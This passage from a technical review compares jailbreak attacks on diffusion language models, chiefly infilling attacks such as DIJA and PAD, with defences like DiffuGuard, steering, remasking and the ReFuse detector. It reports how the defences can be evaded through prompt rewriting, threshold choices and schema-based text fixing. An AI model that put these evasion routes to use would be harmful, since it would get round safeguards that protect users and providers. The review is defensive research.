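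The repair leaves the fixed words unchanged because it treats them as part of the prompt. Suppose the model filled the blank after "Start with the wheel:" with "take it off the bicycle". On the second attempt, the model can't put the same words in the same places, but it could still give the same instruction by writing "remove it from the frame".

These are the attack success rates on AdvBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The reminder is an instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests.

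| Model and attack | No defence | DiffuGuard | DiffuGuard and reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.7% | 51.9% | 39.0% |
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.7% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 97.9% | 51.5% | 19.0% |
| Dream, DIJA | 99.2% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Dream, PAD | 99.2% | 31.2% | 37.3% |
| MMaDA, DIJA | 98.9% | 53.9% | 39.2% |

The reminder alone barely affected DIJA on LLaDA (97.5%), but it helped once the repair had reopened the blanks.

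Almost all the protection against infilling on LLaDA comes from the repair. DIJA succeeded 98.1% of the time without the repair and 51.9% of the time without the randomness. The randomness causes most of the loss in accuracy. LLaDA's GSM8K score fell from 74.7% to 71.7% with both parts and to 74.5% with the repair alone. Li and colleagues report a negligible effect on speed.

The audit depends heavily on its threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 brought DIJA's success rate on LLaDA back to 96.2%. Attackers can also rewrite their prompts to keep the divergence low. When Li and colleagues had another model do this, PAD's success rate against DiffuGuard with the reminder rose from 24.4% to 65.6% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% on Dream. The software must also be able to identify which part of the input is the request. DIJA and PAD keep it separate from the fixed text, but a user could mix them.

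The divergence measures how much the fixed text changes the model's hidden states, whether or not the result is harmful. A half-finished bread recipe might also trigger the repair, which would replace good words with second choices. Li and colleagues checked for false alarms with 500 harmless requests, but this doesn't show what happens to harmless templates.

Three groups later ran DiffuGuard themselves and reported the results in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026), *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*. The table shows DIJA's success rate without and with DiffuGuard.

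| Test | Requests and judge | LLaDA | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench, GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% → 51.9% | 99.2% → 6.9% |
| Yusuf and colleagues | WildJailbreak, HarmBench classifier | 59.5% → 51.7% | 61.7% → 6.4% |
| *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* | JailbreakBench, average of two judges | 85.5% → 76.5% | 35.8% → 56.7% |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | Mixed set of attacks, WildGuard | 97.1% → 94.3% | 94.3% → 90.3% |

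On LLaDA, the later tests found improvements of 3 to 9 percentage points, far below the original 47. The Dream results conflict even more. Different thresholds, or different ways of separating the request from the template, could produce gaps this large.

The repair itself may cause the rise on Dream. Because the audit checks only the input, it can trigger a repair even if the model has already refused in the blanks, and the software then bans the words of that refusal. In the same test, an attack that adds a fixed adversarial prefix never succeeded on undefended Dream but succeeded 35.4% of the time with DiffuGuard.

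### Overwriting the fixed words

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking* describes a method that may change the user's text. At every denoising step, the software measures how far the average hidden state of the tokens kept so far points in a direction typical of harmful requests. This gives a score s and a gate g between 0 and 1:

$$g=\text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Below the threshold τ, the gate is closed and the model runs as usual. Above it, the software adds a "refusal" vector to the hidden states of the masked positions in proportion to g, and the gate is fully open at τ + δ. To obtain this vector, the researchers masked refusals and compliant answers in the same pattern and averaged the differences between their hidden states.

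After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier estimates whether the answer is becoming unsafe. If so, the software masks that block and 80% of the prompt's tokens, then has the model fill these positions again. In a DIJA attack, the prompt includes the fixed phrases, so this step masks most of them along with most of the request.

On JailbreakBench, the full method lowered DIJA's success rate against LLaDA from 85.5% to 63.4%. When the software left the prompt intact and used only steering and redoing the first block, the rate was 82.0%, so these steps achieve little while the fixed words stay in place. On Dream, the full method made almost no difference (35.8% without it and 36.0% with it).

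Masking all of the prompt instead of 60% cut DIJA's success rate on Dream from 77.9% to 26.5%, as judged by Llama Guard 4. The refusal rate for safe XSTest questions rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But a model that has lost the whole request may write about something else, which counts as neither harm nor refusal, so the XSTest figure is weak evidence of how useful the answers are after a false alarm. Someone editing a document could find most of their own text rewritten.

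The method adds 19.5% to the computation. Checking every block instead of only the first raises this to 39.4% and lowers DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 59.3% to 52.6%.

### Steering only the blanks

The Safety-Aware Denoiser, which Yusuf and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, never changes the prompt's tokens. It uses a collection of known harmful texts, 1,000 from HarmBench in the jailbreak tests. At each step, the software compares the partly filled answer with every text in the collection and averages them, giving more weight to those that match best. This gives a prediction p_unsafe of what an unsafe text would have at each position. The software then moves the model's own prediction p away from it:

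$$p_{new}(v)\ \propto\ p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{p_{unsafe}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The strength β increases as the answer becomes more similar to the collection. Suppose only two words can fill a blank, "lever" with a probability of 60% and "can't" with 40%, and the corresponding probabilities based on the harmful texts are 80% and 20%. With β = 1, "lever" falls to 36% and "can't" rises to 64%.

The idea comes from an exact formula for what a model would predict if its training data contained only safe text. The practical version relies on approximations, and Yusuf and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee safety. The method averages the harmful texts separately at each position, so it can't represent how words depend on one another, a limitation that matters particularly for infilling.

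The table shows results on WildJailbreak requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Each pair gives the figure without the method, then with it. The researchers chose the most successful settings for each case, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

| Model | DIJA success | PAD success | Refusals with no fixed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 59.5%, 57.4% | 45.6%, 29.6% | 87.4%, 6.6% |
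| LLaDA-1.5 | 64.3%, 62.8% | 43.6%, 29.0% | 83.0%, 6.0% |
| Dream | 61.7%, 54.8% | 15.4%, 14.8% | 83.2%, 40.7% |

The method hardly weakens DIJA. It works better against PAD on the LLaDA models, probably because PAD fixes only a few connecting words and leaves long stretches of text that the steering can affect.

The last column shows a serious side effect. With no fixed text, LLaDA almost stopped refusing, yet the share of harmful answers stayed near 4%. Most of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful, so users no longer got the clear refusal they would otherwise have received. Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style, which could explain part of the drop.

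The steering requires no retraining, but it adds a comparison with every reference text to each step where it is active. In the jailbreak tests, it was active for roughly the first 18 of 64 steps.

### What a filter has to read

A filter classifies text as harmful or harmless and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes between a filter's tasks of judging a user's request and judging an answer in light of that request. Infilling doesn't fit neatly into either task because the user writes part of the answer.

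Suppose a filter has to catch bread recipes. A user fixes "Bake at ___ degrees for ___ minutes", and the model fills in "220" and "40". The filter needs to check the combined text to find the recipe, because the fixed text contains no temperature or time and the model's contribution is only two numbers.

This is a practical problem because the fixed text in DIJA and PAD is deliberately neutral. Checking the request and the fixed text together helps, but the split attack on output schemas often got past GPT-4o even when it checked both parts.

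### Filters tested against infilling

Hazimeh and colleagues ran the most direct test of filters against infilling. They trained two simple classifiers on the hidden states of an unchanged diffusion model. One uses the hidden states for the user's input, including any fixed text in it. The other uses those for the masked answer positions before the model has filled any of them, which is possible because a diffusion model computes a hidden state for every position from the start.

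Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two harm scores:

$$s=\lambda\,p_{input}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{answer}$$

If s reaches a threshold, the software returns a standard refusal and generates nothing. The researchers chose λ and the threshold on validation data to balance missed harm against false alarms. The training set had 1,024 openly harmful requests, 1,024 harmless ones and no infilling attacks.

The table gives attack success rates with WildGuard as the judge. The last column is the share of safe XSTest questions that LLaDA or the filter refused.

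| Filter | DIJA on LLaDA | PAD on LLaDA | DIJA on Dream | Safe questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 67.2% | 94.3% | 12.2% |
| Input classifier | 63.4% | 1.7% | 79.4% | 12.2% |
| Answer classifier | 6.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 8.6% | 1.1% | 22.9% | 15.6% |

The input classifier misses surprisingly many DIJA attacks, given that DIJA leaves the harmful request undisguised. The classifier averages the hidden states over the whole input, so the neutral phrases and masks probably dilute the signal from the request. When the same classifier was given plain HarmBench requests, only 1.1% got through and produced a harmful answer. A service that receives the request and the partly written answer in separate fields could therefore check the request alone first. Attackers would then have reason to disguise the request, and ReFuse is weaker against disguised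 requests. ReNeLLM, which disguises them, still succeeded on 14.4% of requests to LLaDA and 87.2% of those to Dream.

The order of processing also affects detection. A prefill can't alter what a left-to-right model has already computed about the request, so Kwon recommends monitoring at that point. In a diffusion model, the answer positions can influence the request's hidden states. When Hazimeh and colleagues computed the input score with the masked answer attached, DIJA got past the input classifier 85.7% of the time instead of 63.4%. Computing both scores in a single run takes one fewer pass through the model, but it raised DIJA's success against the combined detector from 8.6% to 26.9% and refusals on ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions from 0.7% to 4.6%.

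These harmless tests used ordinary questions, so they don't show how often the filter would block a harmless document with blanks in it, which is what a legitimate user of infilling would send. If templates alone shift the hidden states at the answer positions, false alarms could be much more common on such documents than on XSTest.

Hazimeh and colleagues also let an attacker see the detector's score while rewriting requests with PAIR. After nine rounds, at least one version had succeeded for 11.1% of the harmful goals. They didn't let a DIJA attacker see the score.

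A perplexity filter is a simpler defence that measures how improbable the input is under an ordinary language model and rejects anything above a threshold. Li and colleagues found that it cut DIJA's success rate on LLaDA only from 98.7% to 90.2%, while Yusuf and colleagues measured a fall from 59.5% to 12.2%. Different thresholds may explain much of the gap. But text full of masks is improbable whether or not the request is harmful, so a filter strict enough to stop DIJA would probably also block much legitimate infilling.

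Bach and colleagues' measure of refusal before the first denoising step fails on DIJA, so they add signals from the denoising process. They track how fast the model's predictions change from one step to the next. Their theorem gives a minimum amount of change for any answer that shifts from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance. DIJA's fixed text often removes the lean towards refusal before the first step, and then the theorem guarantees no minimum. In stress tests of known attacks, every version that evaded all their signals also failed to produce harmful content. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover attacks designed against the detector.

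A classifier that filters finished answers can read the fixed and generated text together, but only after the model has generated the whole answer. Researchers have mostly used such classifiers to judge attacks, but comparing their labels with people's gives a rough idea of how well they would work as filters. Llama Guard 3 labelled as harmful 86.5% of the answers that PAD obtained from LLaDA on AdvBench requests, and 70.4% of those from Dream. Human reviewers checked 200 answers from each model and counted 91.5% and 90.0% as successful attacks. As a filter, Llama Guard would thus have missed about one in twenty successful attacks on LLaDA and one in five on Dream. Some of the missed answers may have been harmless, because the reviewers counted any answer that didn't try to refuse.

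Hosted services already combine models with filters. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page describes classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and life sciences content. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, a different Claude model answers flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Day 0 Support* by LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models. Citing Anthropic, LiteLLM says such requests occur in under 5% of sessions.

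### Who can fix output tokens today

Anthropic offered prefills to developers in 2024 but has since withdrawn them from its newer models. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, explained in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, a release note from April 2026, that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefills. The limit applies whether customers reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. Anthropic's *migration guide* lists the same limit for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its documentation lists it for Fable 5.2, where a request with a prefill returns an error.

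Anthropic found that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefills, but customers cannot exploit this through the ordinary interface.

Safety may not be the only reason for the change. Developers can't switch off reasoning in the Fable models, which automatically adjust when and how much they reason, and a prefilled answer could bypass that reasoning. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also reject forced tool calls, in which the developer requires the model to begin by calling an outside program.

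Anthropic has also made it harder to edit a model's reasoning. The interface returns reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, so they can't write their own text into it. In a longer conversation, the developer sends these blocks back with each new message. According to Anthropic's support page, affected accounts get an error if they have changed anything before a block. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce this for every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A developer can still edit earlier messages by dropping the blocks that come after the edit, but the model then loses that reasoning.

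Structured output remains available, and OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, recommends it to Fable 5.1 users who had relied on forced tool calls to get JSON. Attackers may therefore still be able to fix text by putting literal sentences in a schema, though the earlier tests of that attack didn't include Claude. A provider could keep structured output and close most of this gap by limiting how much literal text a schema may contain, or by always allowing a refusal in place of the required format.

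For a diffusion model, the important limit on access is whether users can send masks inside a partly written answer. DIJA needs an interface that allows this, as He and colleagues point out. A chat-only service can withhold that interface, as long as its software treats a mask marker typed into a message as ordinary text. Inception can do this for Mercury because it runs the model and sells access to it. Withholding masks doesn't stop attacks that put the unfinished document in the prompt, such as the context nesting that worked on Gemini Diffusion.

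None of these limits apply to models with public weights. Anyone who runs LLaDA, Dream or DiffusionGemma can fix any token and leave out the filters and decoding rules. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and users can change the weights too. A company that hosts such a model can still protect its own service, but it can't stop people from running the model elsewhere.

### What users lose

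Developers used prefills for ordinary purposes, such as making an answer begin with the opening bracket of a JSON object. When Anthropic removed the feature, some programs broke. A user reported on Google's developer forum, in *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, that chat still worked but creating a file failed, apparently because the program relied on a prefill. Agno changed its software to add a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with the model's turn.

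Most uses of prefilling have a substitute. Structured output enforces a format more reliably than a prefilled opening bracket, and Anthropic suggests putting other instructions in the system prompt. But an instruction can't guarantee exact wording, so it doesn't fully replace prefilling for a developer who wants a model to continue a half-written paragraph word for word. For most chat products this loss seems minor compared with the risk, given that prefill attacks succeeded on nearly every open model that Struppek and colleagues tested.

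Removing infilling would be a much greater loss, because code autocomplete depends on it and no substitute works as well. It would also take away one of the main reasons to use a diffusion model.

A service that still offers infilling can let the model refuse the whole task. ReFuse does this by returning a standard message in place of the document, so the refusal doesn't have to fit between the user's words. The service could check the request alone, then the request with the partly written answer, and finally the completed text. Each check adds delay, which matters most for autocomplete because people expect suggestions almost immediately. Before relying on such a system, a provider would need to measure false alarms on real documents with blanks, including medical forms and security code.
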